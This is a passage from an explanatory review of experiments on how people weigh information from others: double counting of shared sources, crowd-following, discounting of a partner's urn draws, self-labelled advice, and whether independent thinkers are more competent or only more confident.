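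The results were much worse when four people moved at a time and saw only what earlier groups had entered. Suppose the first four receive 2, −1, 3 and 1, which add up to 5. The next four receive 1, 0, 2 and −2. Each adds 5 to their own number, so they enter 6, 5, 7 and 3. These entries add up to 21, but each includes the first group's 5. A person in the third group therefore has to subtract 5 from 21 three times to get 6, the true sum of the eight numbers. If she adds up all eight entries, she gets 26.

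Economists call this kind of subtraction anti-imitation, because it means moving away from what some people said. Eyster and colleagues give the example of financial analysts who all praised a company yesterday and have since read each other's reports. If one of them now writes a report that is merely good, she has probably learned something bad about the company.

Participants in the third group subtracted in roughly 35 percent of cases, and those in later groups did so in about 10 percent. By the end of most games, entries were ten times too far from zero. On average, participants would have earned more by stating their own number and ignoring everyone else. Eyster and colleagues describe this as the first experiment in which the chance to learn from predecessors left people worse off on average.

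The adding task probably exaggerates the harm from double counting. A sum can grow without limit, so every repetition makes the error larger. On a yes-or-no question, double counting often leaves the answer unchanged and only makes people too confident in it. Eyster and colleagues also point out that people may handle real opinions better than numbers, or may handle them worse because the repetition is rarely so easy to see in real situations.

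Their comparison still shows that the order in which people speak matters. In most urn experiments people guess one at a time, and Angrisani and colleagues found that players in that arrangement discounted others instead of double counting them. Farmers who all choose their doses at the start of each season are more like the groups of four. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful*, prove that in most natural arrangements other than a single line, a rational person must anti-imitate someone. A person who never anti-imitates should essentially imitate only one of the people who share a source. Our farmer could follow this rule by listening to one of the six farmers and ignoring the other five.

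People also make this mistake with ordinary text. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil had participants read several articles that supported the same conclusion. The articles relied either on different original sources or all on the same one. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even right after saying that agreement between independent sources is more believable.

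A later study, *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, 2022), suggests a partial defence of the readers, who may not have been sure that the different sources were independent, since experts often use the same data. When the experimenters made it clear that the sources were independent, participants trusted a real consensus more than a repeated source. People can therefore take shared sources into account when someone points them out, but they may not look for them unprompted.

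### Following a crowd against good evidence

March and Ziegelmeyer looked for excessive reliance on others in a version of the urn game that gave some people excellent private information. In each of nine sessions, seven students guessed in public with signals that were right two times in three. Eight others watched these guesses and made their own in private. The watchers' signals were right 57, 67 or 86 percent of the time, depending on the part of the session.

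As in the standard urn game, a long run of public guesses was worth only about two of the public players' signals, so a watcher with an 86 percent signal should never follow the crowd. Nevertheless, watchers with excellent signals often gave in when the majority was large:

| Size of the majority against the watcher's signal | Followed it with a 57% signal | Followed it with a 67% signal | Followed it with an 86% signal | Chance that following was right with an 86% signal |
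|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| 2 | 82% | 72% | 18% | 33% |
| 3 | 88% | 82% | 36% | 33% |
| 4 | 91% | 89% | 50% | 32% |
| 5 or more | 94% | 91% | 53% | 38% |

(The size of a majority is the number of guesses by which one answer leads.)

As the majority grew beyond two, the share of watchers who followed it almost tripled, but the chance that following it was right hardly changed. Watchers treated each extra guess as new evidence, although it mostly repeated earlier ones. After seeing others' guesses, watchers with excellent signals made the better choice 92 percent of the time, down from 98 percent.

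The same watchers followed others too little when their own signals were poor. When their signal was 57 percent accurate and a majority of one went against it, the odds favoured following the majority by 1.75 to 1, but they did so only about half the time. They took the quality of their signal into account, though not enough.

Trust in other people does not fully explain the excessive following. In another experiment, March and Ziegelmeyer showed watchers other signals directly instead of guesses based on them. Watchers with excellent signals of their own still abandoned them too easily, and were evenly split between following and abandoning them when the odds favoured their own signal by 1.4 to 1. They did worse when they saw guesses by perfectly rational computer players, because they had to work out which guesses just copied earlier ones. When the guesses came from people, watchers did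 about as well as they had with the signals alone. Doubts about other people's competence make people learn too little from others in most experiments, but here they limited excessive following.

Of the 72 watchers, about a third learned well from the crowd, a third followed it too readily and a third relied too much on their own signals. Duffy and colleagues found a similar split, although the tasks were quite different.

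### Middling weights in different situations

The findings conflict less than they seem to if people give others' opinions a moderate weight and adjust it too little from case to case. Someone who always moves 30 percent of the way towards another person's estimate gives it too little weight when 50 percent would be best, and too much when 10 percent would be.

Several earlier results fit this description. Hofmans and van den Bos's participants weighted other people's estimates about correctly when they had plenty of evidence of their own, but gave them only about half the right weight when they had little. The students in Yaniv's study gave a weight of around 0.3 even to computer-generated advice that contained no information. By the empirical benchmark this was over-use, though they had no way of knowing the advice was worthless.

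Lecture slides by Matthew Rabin, *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (2013), describe a similar combination. People infer too little from others' behaviour, but when they do pay attention to it, they tend to take it at face value. Suppose our farmer gives each neighbour's opinion half the weight of her own evidence, and never asks where the opinion came from. If all of them are as well informed as she is, she makes these mistakes:

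| Neighbours who agree | Total weight she gives them | Correct weight if each judged independently | Correct weight if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

With one neighbour, she gives too little weight to what he knows. With two who repeat the same source, she gives the source the right weight because her mistakes happen to cancel out. With six who repeat it, she gives it three times the weight it deserves, even though she discounts each neighbour. If the six judged independently, she would give them only half the weight they deserve, so a large majority is not in itself a reason to be sceptical.

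This simple rule does not fit Angrisani and colleagues' players, who did not double count. It also does not explain which source people look at when they have to choose. Morin and colleagues note that people who have to ask for social information tend to ask for too much, citing Goeree and Yariv's experiment and an earlier one by Duffy and colleagues. But the tendency is not general. Some participants in the trial-and-error experiments never looked at others' choices, even for free, and participants in the newer game erred equally often in both directions.

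The count of 45 studies to four therefore shows clearly that people use too little of what they hear from another person who is about as well informed as they are, which is a common and important case. It doesn't show that they would also discount a rumour they hear from all sides.

### Outside the laboratory

Researchers who study cultural evolution have often pointed to cases in which people seem to copy far too much. Morin and colleagues list examples such as imitating celebrity suicides and copying prestigious people on subjects those people know nothing about. These cases show that copying can do terrible harm, but not how often it does. People notice when someone copies a disastrous example, but not when a farmer ignores a neighbour's good advice and harvests a little less for ten years.

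Field experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose in advance what to measure. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2021) cite several which found that people are more likely to pay their taxes, save energy or give to charity after learning that most others do. These experiments can't show that people respond too much to what others do, since there is no correct donation, for example, to compare with the actual one. Someone who hears that most households have cut their electricity use may also have learned that it can be done without much trouble.

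Morin and colleagues cite vaccine refusal, scepticism about climate change and the frequent failure of mass persuasion as evidence that people also ignore others outside the laboratory. These examples are not clear cases of relying on others too little either. Someone who refuses a vaccine may be ignoring doctors while following friends or an online group, and so may rely too little on one source and too much on another. People who resist propaganda may be right to do so, because its makers are not trying to inform them.

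Morin and colleagues argue more convincingly that many experiments resemble ordinary life. People often have to revise a guess about a price, a date or a medical forecast after hearing someone else's, and it is hard to see why they would heed others much more at home than in a laboratory. One important difference from most experiments is that people outside the laboratory have usually formed their opinions after seeing what others thought or did. They write restaurant reviews after reading earlier reviews, and farmers choose a dose after seeing last year's choices, so their opinions probably share sources much more often than opinions in the standard tasks do.

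People make some allowance for the age of what they hear. Duffy and colleagues cite a survey in which 85 percent of consumers claimed to disregard online reviews of local businesses that were more than three months old. But it is usually harder to see that several people got their information from the same source than to see how old a review is. Our farmer may hardly think about the result of the one neighbour who tested a new dose, yet plant more pineapple because everyone at the market expects higher prices, without finding out that they all heard it from the same trader.

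## Why do people discount what others know?

People give more weight to information they produced themselves than to equally good information from someone else, even when they have no reason to doubt the other person. In many experiments, doubts about other people's reasoning add to this effect. None of the proposed causes explains the results of every task.

Most experiments can't separate the causes. If our farmer gives Kofi's estimate too little weight, she may think he judges badly, suspect him of hiding something, or find her own estimate more convincing just because it is hers. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) removed the first two possibilities by letting people learn from balls that somebody else had drawn from an urn.

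### Two people and one urn

Participants guessed how many of an urn's 20 balls were red, knowing that any number from 4 to 16 was equally likely. Each drew one, five or nine balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and a partner did the same from the same urn. In the first two experiments, a perfect guess earned both partners 105 rupees, close to a third of what participants usually made in a day, and they lost 15 rupees for each ball the guess was off. The experimenters paid both partners for one of their two guesses, picked at random, so neither could gain by hiding their own draws or ignoring the other's.

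Conlon and colleagues then fitted this equation to the guesses:

guess = a + b₁ × (own red draws − own white draws) + b₂ × (partner's red draws − partner's white draws)

If b₁ is 0.5, each extra red ball that a participant draws raises her guess by half a ball. Her partner's red balls are as informative as her own, so b₁ and b₂ should be equal.

The first experiment took place in 2019 in Chennai, India, with 500 people who averaged about eight years of schooling. In one round, each person played alone and drew both sets of balls. In other rounds, a partner drew the second set, and the two could talk face to face before making their final guesses in private. Participants responded 54 percent less to their partner's draws than to a second set of their own.

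Poor communication could explain this. The conversations lasted 48 seconds on average, and in about half of them neither partner mentioned which colours they had drawn. So in another round the experimenter told participants exactly what their partner had drawn, for example three red balls and two white ones. This did not help. Before they had a chance to talk, participants responded 87 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own, and the data are compatible with them ignoring their partner's draws completely.

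In the second experiment, with 292 new participants in Chennai, partners sat side by side in one round and watched each other draw. They still responded 41 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own. In the third experiment, 4,489 people in Britain and the United States did the task online, clicking on an animated urn to draw from it. The difference was 17 percent. It fell to 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, when participants' own balls appeared without a click.

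| Experiment | How participants learned of the partner's draws | Response to own draws | Response to partner's draws | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chennai | Discussion | 0.52 | 0.24 | 54% |
| 1. Chennai | Experimenter's report | 0.52 | 0.07 | 87% |
| 1. Chennai | Report, then discussion | 0.52 | 0.28 | 46% |
| 2. Chennai | Discussion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 87% |
| 2. Chennai | Experimenter's report | 0.59 | 0.25 | 58% |
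| 2. Chennai | Report before drawing their own | 0.74 | 0.34 | 53% |
| 2. Chennai | Watching the partner draw | 0.63 | 0.37 | 41% |
| 3. Online | Written report | 0.52 | 0.43 | 17% |
| 3. Online | Watching an animation | 0.53 | 0.42 | 19% |
| 3. Online | Watching an animation, with no click for their own draws | 0.48 | 0.46 | 4% |

(For the first experiment, the response to own draws comes from the second set in the round that participants played alone.)

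The discount cost participants money. In the first experiment, each extra ball in a participant's own second set raised the expected earnings from a guess by 3.31 rupees, but after a discussion, each extra ball the partner had drawn raised them by only 0.57 rupees.

### Explanations that the urn removes

Players in the usual urn guessing game see only earlier guesses, so they may reasonably worry that a predecessor misunderstood the task. In Conlon and colleagues' experiment, participants learned which balls their partner had drawn, so the partner's reasoning didn't matter. Drawing a ball also takes no skill, so participants had no good reason to think they were better at it than their partner.

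Someone might distrust a partner's account or an experimenter's report, but not a ball they watched come out of the urn. The result for watching is imprecise, because the Covid-19 pandemic stopped the second experiment at 292 of a planned 800 people. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 80 percent. The online experiment is much more precise and supports the same conclusion. People who watched an animation of their partner's draws discounted them as much as people who read a summary.

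Conlon and colleagues also tested whether rivalry explains the discounting by telling some online participants that their partner would only draw balls and not guess. These participants discounted their partner's draws at least as much as the others did. Raising the payments by half in Chennai and doubling them online made no clear difference.

Some participants in Chennai may have thought that their partner had a different urn, in which case they were right to ignore the partner's balls. The experimenters told them that it was the same urn, but the comprehension questions listed for Chennai do not cover this. Online participants had to answer a question about it correctly before starting, which may be one reason the difference was smaller online.

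People don't seem to discount their partner's draws on purpose. After the online experiment, 77 percent said they had treated both sets of draws the same, yet these people responded 15 percent less to their partner's. Only 14 percent said they had used their own draws more. Some of them explained that they had received more balls than their partner, which is a good reason.

People also discount what others know when they have no opinion of their own to defend. Some online participants learned of their partner's draws before drawing anything themselves, and made a first guess from those draws alone. In the first round, those who read a report of the partner's draws responded 36 percent less to it than other participants did to balls they had drawn themselves. Ignoring part of the evidence only left their guesses too close to the middle of the range.

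### Producing information yourself

The click seems to matter, because nothing else differed between the online version with a 19 percent difference and the one with a 4 percent difference. In both, participants saw the same animation for both sets of draws, under a label such as "Your first marble" or "Partner's first marble". The label alone had little effect. Conlon and colleagues suggest that taking an action to get information draws attention to that information, which then stands out when people make a decision.

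Evidence on memory gives this idea some support. In a surprise test after the last round, 60 percent of participants could recall their own draws exactly and 55 percent could recall their partner's. But people who remembered both sets perfectly still responded 9 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own, a difference just short of statistical significance. Forgetting may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. No experiment has yet varied memory to test this.

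The case for clicking is weaker than the drop from 19 to 4 percent suggests. The equation counts only the surplus of red over white, so one red ball counts the same as five red and four white, though a good reasoner would not treat them the same. Conlon and colleagues also estimated a model that accounts for the number of balls, and in it participants who didn't click still gave their partner's draws about a fifth less weight than their own, compared with a third less for those who clicked and watched.

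Removing the click also didn't make people use the evidence more fully. Their response to their partner's draws rose from 0.42 to 0.46, while their response to their own fell from 0.53 to 0.48, so the total stayed at about 0.95. To help people learn from others, it would be better to involve them in uncovering others' information than to make their own less engaging. For example, our farmer could measure Kofi's harvest herself instead of hearing about it. Conlon and colleagues propose testing this but did not do so.

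### Why the size varies so much

Some of the variation in the discount is due to chance. In the first Chennai experiment, the discount was larger after the experimenter's report than after a discussion, but in the second it was smaller, although the procedures were almost the same. With a few hundred people making one guess each, figures like 87 and 58 percent are too rough to compare closely. Conlon and colleagues could not rule out that the true difference was the same in all six versions of the second experiment.

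People responded to their own draws about equally in Chennai and online, but they responded much more to their partner's draws online, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Education is one possible reason, since online participants had about 15 years of schooling. However, within each of the three experiments, less educated people did not discount their partner's draws more than better educated people did. The online task may instead have made people's own draws and their partner's more alike, because participants never met their partner and clicking a mouse is less memorable than reaching into an urn.

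How much people discount others' information also depends on their relationship to the other person. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning in the Household* that husbands responded less than half as much to information their wives had discovered as to their own, even when they knew exactly what their wives had found. Wives did not discount their husbands' information in this way, though both women and men heavily discounted information from strangers.

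Dividing the response to the partner's draws by the total response to both sets gives a figure roughly comparable to the weight of advice. This figure is 0.45 for people who read a report online and 0.37 for people in Chennai who watched their partner draw. In advice experiments, people give neutrally described advisors a weight of about 0.36, and most of those experiments resemble the online one in their participants and setting. If the comparison is fair, people discount advice only partly because they produced their own information themselves.

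There is also evidence that people who see others' signals directly don't always favour their own. March and Ziegelmeyer's watchers had excellent signals but gave them up too easily when they could see other people's. Conlon and colleagues gave both partners equally reliable balls, so their experiments don't show what happens when one source is much better than the other.

### Estimates with the wrong name on them

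Before the urn experiments, the leading explanation for why people discount advice was that they know the reasons for their own opinions but not for anyone else's. That would make it sensible to give their own opinions more weight.

Harvey and Harries (2004), in *Effects of judges' forecasting on their later combination of forecasts*, asked people to combine forecasts from four advisors. One of the four was sometimes the participant's own earlier forecast. The experimenters did not always label it correctly, and sometimes told people that a forecast was theirs when it was not. Participants gave a forecast extra weight if it was really theirs or if they merely believed it was.

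Emmanuel Trouche, Hugo Mercier and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each answer again beside one from "another participant" and could revise it. On one or two questions, the researchers switched the labels. For instance, someone who had answered 65 for Brazil was told that she had answered 76 and somebody else had answered 65. If she relied on her reasons, she should have moved most of the way back to 65.

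Most people did not notice the switch, and they favoured the number with their name on it:

| Experiment | People who did not notice | Weight on another person's answer | Weight on their own real answer, labelled as another person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An invented number in place of their answer | 76 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. Their answers to two questions swapped | 84 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. The same, with both numbers changed by one year | 33 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
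| 4. Swapped answers, under time pressure | 37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The label mattered more than the answer's real origin. If only the label mattered, the last two columns would be the same. If only the real origin mattered, the weight in the last column would be 0.77 in the first experiment, because people would stick to their real answer as firmly as they normally do. It was 0.39, less than a third of the way from 0.23 to 0.77. The real origin mattered even less in the other experiments.

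The somewhat higher weights in the last column may mean that people partly recovered their reasons. But Trouche and colleagues point out that people tend to believe statements they have seen before, and participants had already seen their real answer. This would explain why the weight was highest in the first experiment, where the real answer was familiar and the invented one was new.

These experiments leave out the people who noticed the switch, between 16 and 32 percent of each group. Those who remembered their reasons best were probably the most likely to notice. The results show that people can favour an estimate without knowing any reasons for it, but they may understate how much reasons matter to those who remember them. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* also supports the main conclusion. Trouche and colleagues report that people in that experiment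 discounted advice just as much when they could no longer see the information behind their own estimate.

People might also discount advice because they invent reasons for whatever answer they believe is theirs. The fourth experiment tested this by asking participants to answer as quickly as possible, and they discounted advice as much as before. The test was mild, because their average time fell only from 6.3 seconds to 5.4. Other evidence suggests that inventing reasons does have an effect. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews explanations for discounting, describes an experiment in which people took more advice after thinking of reasons it might be right, and less after thinking of reasons it might be wrong.

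Knowing one's own reasons better than other people's can't explain the discounting in the urn experiments, because a participant who watches her partner draw three red balls knows exactly as much about those balls as about the ones she drew herself.

### Anchoring and reluctance to change one's mind

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered, even if it is irrelevant. A judge's first estimate might act as an anchor and keep her final estimate close to it. But anchoring effects are usually brief, and Harvey and Harries found that people favoured their own estimates even after doing several other tasks in between. The first label-switching experiment is even harder to reconcile with anchoring, because participants favoured an invented number over one they had produced themselves, although they were seeing the invented number for the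 first time.

People can discount others' estimates without first stating their own. In one of the calorie experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, none of the 89 students gave an estimate before seeing other people's. Those who knew which food each question was about were less accurate than those who didn't, with an average error of 76 calories compared with 66, presumably because they had silently formed an opinion and favoured the estimates close to it.

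Anchoring could even increase the use of advice, because another person's number can also be an anchor. *Context of advice* describes participants who gave some weight to numbers they knew came from a random number generator.

People respond too little to evidence in general, which makes them less accurate, but this doesn't explain why they treat their own evidence differently from other people's. In the first urn experiment, a perfect reasoner trying to earn as much as possible would have raised her guess by about 0.72 for each extra red ball, while participants who drew all the balls themselves raised theirs by 0.52. But those participants responded slightly more to their second set of draws than to their first, so they were willing to revise a guess they had already made. Morin and colleagues find the same contrast in tasks where people learn by trial and error, in which participants often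 make nearly the best use of their own results and poor use of other people's.

### Wariness of being misled

Trouche and colleagues prefer an evolutionary explanation. Other people's interests rarely match ours perfectly, so it may be safer to distrust what they say when it conflicts with our beliefs. The researchers see this distrust as part of "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms that protect people from false or harmful information. On this view, people discount others' opinions by default, and stop when they trust the source or hear a convincing argument.

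People do take more advice when it comes from experts or with good arguments, as the theory predicts. The theory also fits De Filippis and colleagues' finding that people accepted a predecessor's number almost completely until their own ball contradicted it. But someone who simply wanted to be accurate would also pay more attention to experts and good arguments, so this evidence doesn't show that people evolved a special defence against deception.

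Morin and colleagues note that hardly anyone in these experiments is trying to tell participants anything. The main exception is the urn guessing game, where players know that others will see their guesses. People seem to trust others more in that game, and in a similar task they were more likely to follow a predecessor's advice than to copy their choice. If people were mainly afraid of manipulation, they should have been more suspicious of the advice. Morin and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because no experiment has clearly varied whether the source meant to inform the participant.

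Wariness should also fade between people who depend on each other. But in a study described in *Context of advice*, long-term dance partners estimated how professionals had rated their performances, and they discounted each other's estimates as much as strangers usually do. Husbands discounted what their wives had found, though they had little reason to fear deception. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel raised a more general objection in an online discussion with Mercier (Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*). Conversation normally depends on assuming that speakers are trying to cooperate, which would be hard to combine with suspicion of everything they say.

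*Context of advice* argues that it makes sense to be wary of advice even when the adviser means well. Kofi may be honest and competent but have spent only a minute on our farmer's problem, or he may misunderstand what she wants, or she may misunderstand his answer. Advice would then usually be less useful than an equally careful opinion of one's own, and people might bring that expectation into the laboratory. The paper's computer simulations show that discounting can evolve under such conditions, but not that it did evolve this way in humans.

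The chapter also reports that people given two, four or eight other opinions discounted them about equally, as if a group were one person. This kind of wariness has trouble explaining that result, because although a noisy source deserves less weight, eight noisy sources that agree deserve much more than one.

The urn results are even harder to explain by vigilance. If people were vigilant out of habit, even where they could not be deceived, they should discount any ball labelled as their partner's. But in the simple equation, the discount nearly vanished when participants no longer clicked to draw their own balls, although the label stayed the same. Vigilance also depends on a conflict with existing beliefs, but people discounted their partner's draws in the first round, before they had drawn anything themselves.

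### Does information from others feel riskier?

If people distrust what they learn from others, they should be reluctant to bet on it. Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, tested this with 240 adults in Britain who played an online farming game. Players first saw ten harvests of each of two crops to learn how much they paid. One group grew the crops themselves. A second group chose which of two other players to copy and saw what that player earned. A third did the same, but also saw a sign of each player's wealth, ranging from a basket to an industrial harvester. All three groups saw the same payouts in random order.

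Participants then picked the crop they thought was better. In 20 more rounds, they chose between that crop, whose harvest varied, and a new crop with a guaranteed payout. Those who found information from others riskier should have chosen the guaranteed payout more often.

People who had copied players without signs of wealth gambled on the uncertain crop very slightly less than people who had grown the crops themselves, and those who saw the signs gambled somewhat more. Both differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

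Suppose a typical participant who grew the crops herself would take the gamble half the time. Given the margins of error, the plausible range is then 38 to 60 percent for someone who learned from players without signs of wealth, and 46 to 67 percent for someone who saw the signs. So the study makes it unlikely that learning from others causes a large increase in caution, such as a fall from 50 to 30 percent. But a fall from 50 to 42 percent among those who saw no signs of wealth would be quite compatible with the data. By comparison, Conlon and colleagues had about a thousand people make five guesses each in the version where they found a difference of 17 percent.

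Even a very precise result would leave some doubt, because the test assumes that people gamble less when they feel unsure of what they have learned. Participants who said they were more certain of their crop's value did not gamble more and, if anything, gambled slightly less. People could therefore have felt less sure of what they learned from others without showing it in their choices. Participants also didn't have to combine their own results with someone else's, so the game measured how risky the information seemed, not how much weight they would have given it.

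Participants who learned from others remembered less about the payouts, and their estimates of their crop's average value were almost twice as far from the truth. Still, the group without signs of wealth picked the better crop most often, at 85 percent compared with 80 percent for people who grew the crops themselves. The poorer estimates fit the idea that people pay closer attention to results they have produced, but the study was not designed to test this.

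Cruz y Celis Peniche suggests that entertainment may explain better than risk why people under-use what others know. In many earlier experiments, participants got to play only when they tried things for themselves, while looking at others' results was passive. In the farming game, everyone had something to do. This explanation is plausible for tasks where people choose between experimenting and watching, but the study kept entertainment equal across the groups instead of varying it, so a null result neither supports the idea nor rules it out. Boredom also can't easily explain why people give too little weight to an estimate that is already on their screen.

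### Culture and the good of the group

Individualist values are unlikely to be the main cause, since people in East Asia and pastoralists in Bolivia also discount what others know. Discounting was larger in Chennai than among British and American participants, although those experiments differed in much more than culture.

Another explanation comes from the producer–scrounger game, in which copying becomes less useful when too many people copy. People might rely on themselves because they expect others to copy, or because they want to supply the group with fresh information. Morin and colleagues note that the first reason would be mistaken in most experiments, where participants copy too little. The evidence for the second is thin. In one study, people who expressed more generous attitudes on a questionnaire were more likely to seek information themselves, but another study found no link.

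Neither reason applies in the urn experiments. A partner's draw can't be a copy of anything, and nobody else learned from a participant's final private guess. In Chennai, anyone who ignored their partner's draws also lowered the partner's expected earnings. The game could still explain why people differ in how much they learn from others, since it predicts a mixture of producers and scroungers. But it doesn't explain why people learn too little from others on average, with too few eager copiers to balance those who rely on themselves.

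### Different tasks have different causes

Experiments support at least two causes quite well: people favour information that they produced or believe to be theirs, and they doubt other people's reasoning. Each cause is missing from some of the tasks in which people discount others:

| Task | Causes with good support | Common explanations that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing from a shared urn | Having produced the information oneself | Doubt about others' reasoning, knowing one's own reasons |
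| Guessing after others have guessed | Doubt about others' reasoning | Anchoring on an estimate of one's own |
| Taking advice | Believing that an estimate is one's own | Knowing one's own reasons, as the only cause |
| Learning by trial and error | Unclear, perhaps a preference for active exploration | General reluctance to update |

Morin and colleagues argued that active involvement can't be the general cause, because players in the urn guessing game receive both their own and others' information passively and still discount others'. That objection is weaker now, because players see others' guesses instead of the balls they drew, so doubts about others' reasoning can explain the discount there. When March and Ziegelmeyer's participants knew that perfectly rational computer players had made the guesses, they relied too heavily on their own signals far less often. Such doubts can't explain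 Conlon and colleagues' results, so it is reasonable to think that active involvement and doubts about others' reasoning are both causes.

In advice experiments, people probably discount advice for several reasons at once. The judge made one of the two estimates herself, knows little about how the advisor reached his, and may overrate her own ability. Researchers can easily measure the total discount, but separating the effects of these reasons is harder because they usually occur together and may strengthen one another.

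Why people discount what others know is least well understood in trial-and-error tasks. In some of these tasks, participants choose whether to look at others' results at all, so a cause that affects how people weigh information they have already seen can't be the full explanation. People may also avoid copying because it often means a bigger change from what they are doing. In one arrowhead experiment, those who copied changed their designs more than those who didn't. But when experimenters varied whether people could see others' solutions, seeing them made people explore more. Copying therefore probably leads to exploring rather than the reverse, and a general dislike of exploration is unlikely to explain why people copy too little.

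How to help people learn from others depends on why they discount what others know. If our farmer doubts Kofi's judgment, he can show her his harvest records, so she doesn't have to trust his conclusion. If she discounts his results because they aren't hers, the records may not be enough, since people in Chennai discounted even balls they had watched their partner draw. Talking until they agree on a joint estimate may help. *Context of advice* reports a study in which this eliminated the discount. But pairs in Chennai also made a joint guess after talking, and then went back to favouring their own draws in private.

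## Are independent thinkers more competent or only more confident?

People who choose to rely on themselves tend to be more confident than people who consult others, but they did no better at the task in the most direct experiments. More intelligent people may copy others slightly less, and seem better at choosing what to copy.

Suppose our farmer ignores her neighbours' advice about fertilizer while Kofi follows it. According to the competence hypothesis, she ignores it because she is more accurate than he is when each works alone. According to the confidence hypothesis, she ignores it because she believes she is more accurate, whether or not she is. Both hypotheses predict that independent people will be more confident, since people who are good at something usually have some idea of it. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers have to compare people who are equally accurate. If the more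 confident ones still rely more on themselves, confidence matters separately from competence.

It is hard to measure accuracy precisely enough to tell whether independent thinkers are more competent or only more confident. Someone who is right 67 percent of the time will often score anywhere from five to eight on a ten-question test. If two people both score seven and the more confident one is more independent, she may be the better judge, and the test was too short to detect it. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a task that nobody can be good at, or by changing people's confidence without changing their skill.

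A person's confidence also varies from one question to the next. Morgan and colleagues' participants relied on themselves more when they felt sure, which makes sense if people are right more often when they feel sure. The two hypotheses, however, are about differences between people.

### How much independence can skill justify?

When five neighbours judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 67 percent of the time, their majority is right about 80 percent of the time, as an earlier example showed. If our farmer can either judge for herself or hear the majority's answer, but not both, she does better judging for herself only if she is right more than about 80 percent of the time.

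Usually she can combine her own answer with her neighbours' answers. If she is right 80 percent of the time, her answer counts for odds of 4 to 1, and each neighbour's counts for about 2 to 1. If three neighbours disagree with her and two agree, the margin of one vote against her counts for only about 2 to 1, so she should keep her answer. If four disagree and one agrees, the margin of three votes counts for about 8 to 1, so she should switch.

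| Her accuracy alone | When she should switch | Her accuracy if she follows this rule |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | Four or five neighbours disagree | 80% |
| 80% | Four or five neighbours disagree | 86% |
| 90% | All five disagree | 91% |
| 98% | Never | 98% |

A farmer who is right 80 percent of the time should therefore switch in the same cases as an average farmer. Only someone much better than her neighbours should behave differently. Skill justifies more independence when the neighbours all repeat one source, because they then count as a single opinion.

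Some behaviour fits the competence hypothesis. Yaniv's more accurate students took less advice than the others, although skill explained only part of their independence.

### Seeing for yourself or seeing the group's answers

*They don't Know Better than I do* (Yonah and Kessler, 2021) reports five online experiments with 510 people in total. Participants watched 150 moving dots. In most versions, 5 percent of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved randomly. Participants judged the direction, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent, and then saw how a group had supposedly answered. After ten practice rounds, they got a question worth $2, as much as the fee for taking part, and had to choose between watching the dots and seeing the group's answers.

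The first experiment used a group of 20. In the second, the practice dots moved completely at random, and in the third, the group had 200 members. In the fourth, participants advised a stranger called Sarah or John which source to choose, instead of choosing for themselves. In the fifth, they learned the right answer after each practice round. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people who chose or recommended the dots, and the second is for those who chose or recommended the group:

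| Experiment | Share choosing the dots | Confidence in practice | Accuracy in practice | Accuracy on the paid question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Group of 20 | 66% | 72 and 55 | 69% and 69% | 79% and 94% |
| 2. Random practice dots | 45% | 68 and 52 | No right answer | 84% and 96% |
| 3. Group of 200 | 52% | 68 and 60 | 67% and 70% | 85% and 98% |
| 4. Advising a stranger | 71% | 70 and 62 | 64% and 74% | No paid question |
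| 5. With feedback | 68% | 74 and 60 | 67% and 66% | 68% and 94% |

Excluding the second experiment, 64 percent chose or recommended the dots. Those who did had an average confidence of 70.6 across all five experiments, compared with 57.2 for the others. They were no more accurate in practice (66.7 percent against 69.7, again excluding the second experiment). On the paid question they were right 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 95.9 percent for those who saw the group's answers. This difference was statistically significant in the first, third and fifth experiments and just short of significance in the second.

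The second experiment comes closest to an ideal test of the two hypotheses. The practice dots had no common direction, so nobody could judge it better than anyone else. Yet people who later chose the dots had been 16 points more confident than those who chose the group.

However, confidence doesn't explain why fewer people chose the dots in this experiment than in the first. Average confidence was only slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The clear change was that participants now disagreed with the group about half the time. Frequent disagreement may have made them trust the group more, even though they felt almost as sure of their own answers as before.

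People in the fifth experiment probably knew how good the group was. The group's majority was right in all ten practice rounds, while the average participant got about three wrong and was told so each time. Even so, 68 percent of participants chose the dots.

### How large was the mistake?

The group answers that participants saw came from a computer simulation in which each member had an independent 67 percent chance of being right. Yonah and Kessler kept only the results in which the majority was right, so anyone who followed the group on the paid question was certain to answer correctly. The 95.9 percent falls short of 100 only because a few people went against the group.

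Yonah and Kessler calculate that if 20 people are each right 67 percent of the time, a real majority of them would be right about 91 percent of the time. The true figure may be lower, because people who watch the same clip can all make the same mistake when the random dots happen to drift the wrong way. But it would have to be much lower before someone who is right 67 percent of the time should choose the dots over the majority. At 91 percent, choosing the dots cost such a person an average of about 49 cents of the $2.

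In the fourth experiment, people who recommended the dots had been clearly less accurate during practice than those who recommended the group, the opposite of what the competence hypothesis predicts. Yonah and Kessler advise caution because the other experiments did not find this. Their test also treats the 1,020 practice answers as if each came from a different person, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The small overall difference in practice accuracy could well be due to chance. Even so, people who chose the dots were probably at most slightly better than the rest, and they would have needed to be right over 90 percent of the time to justify their choice.

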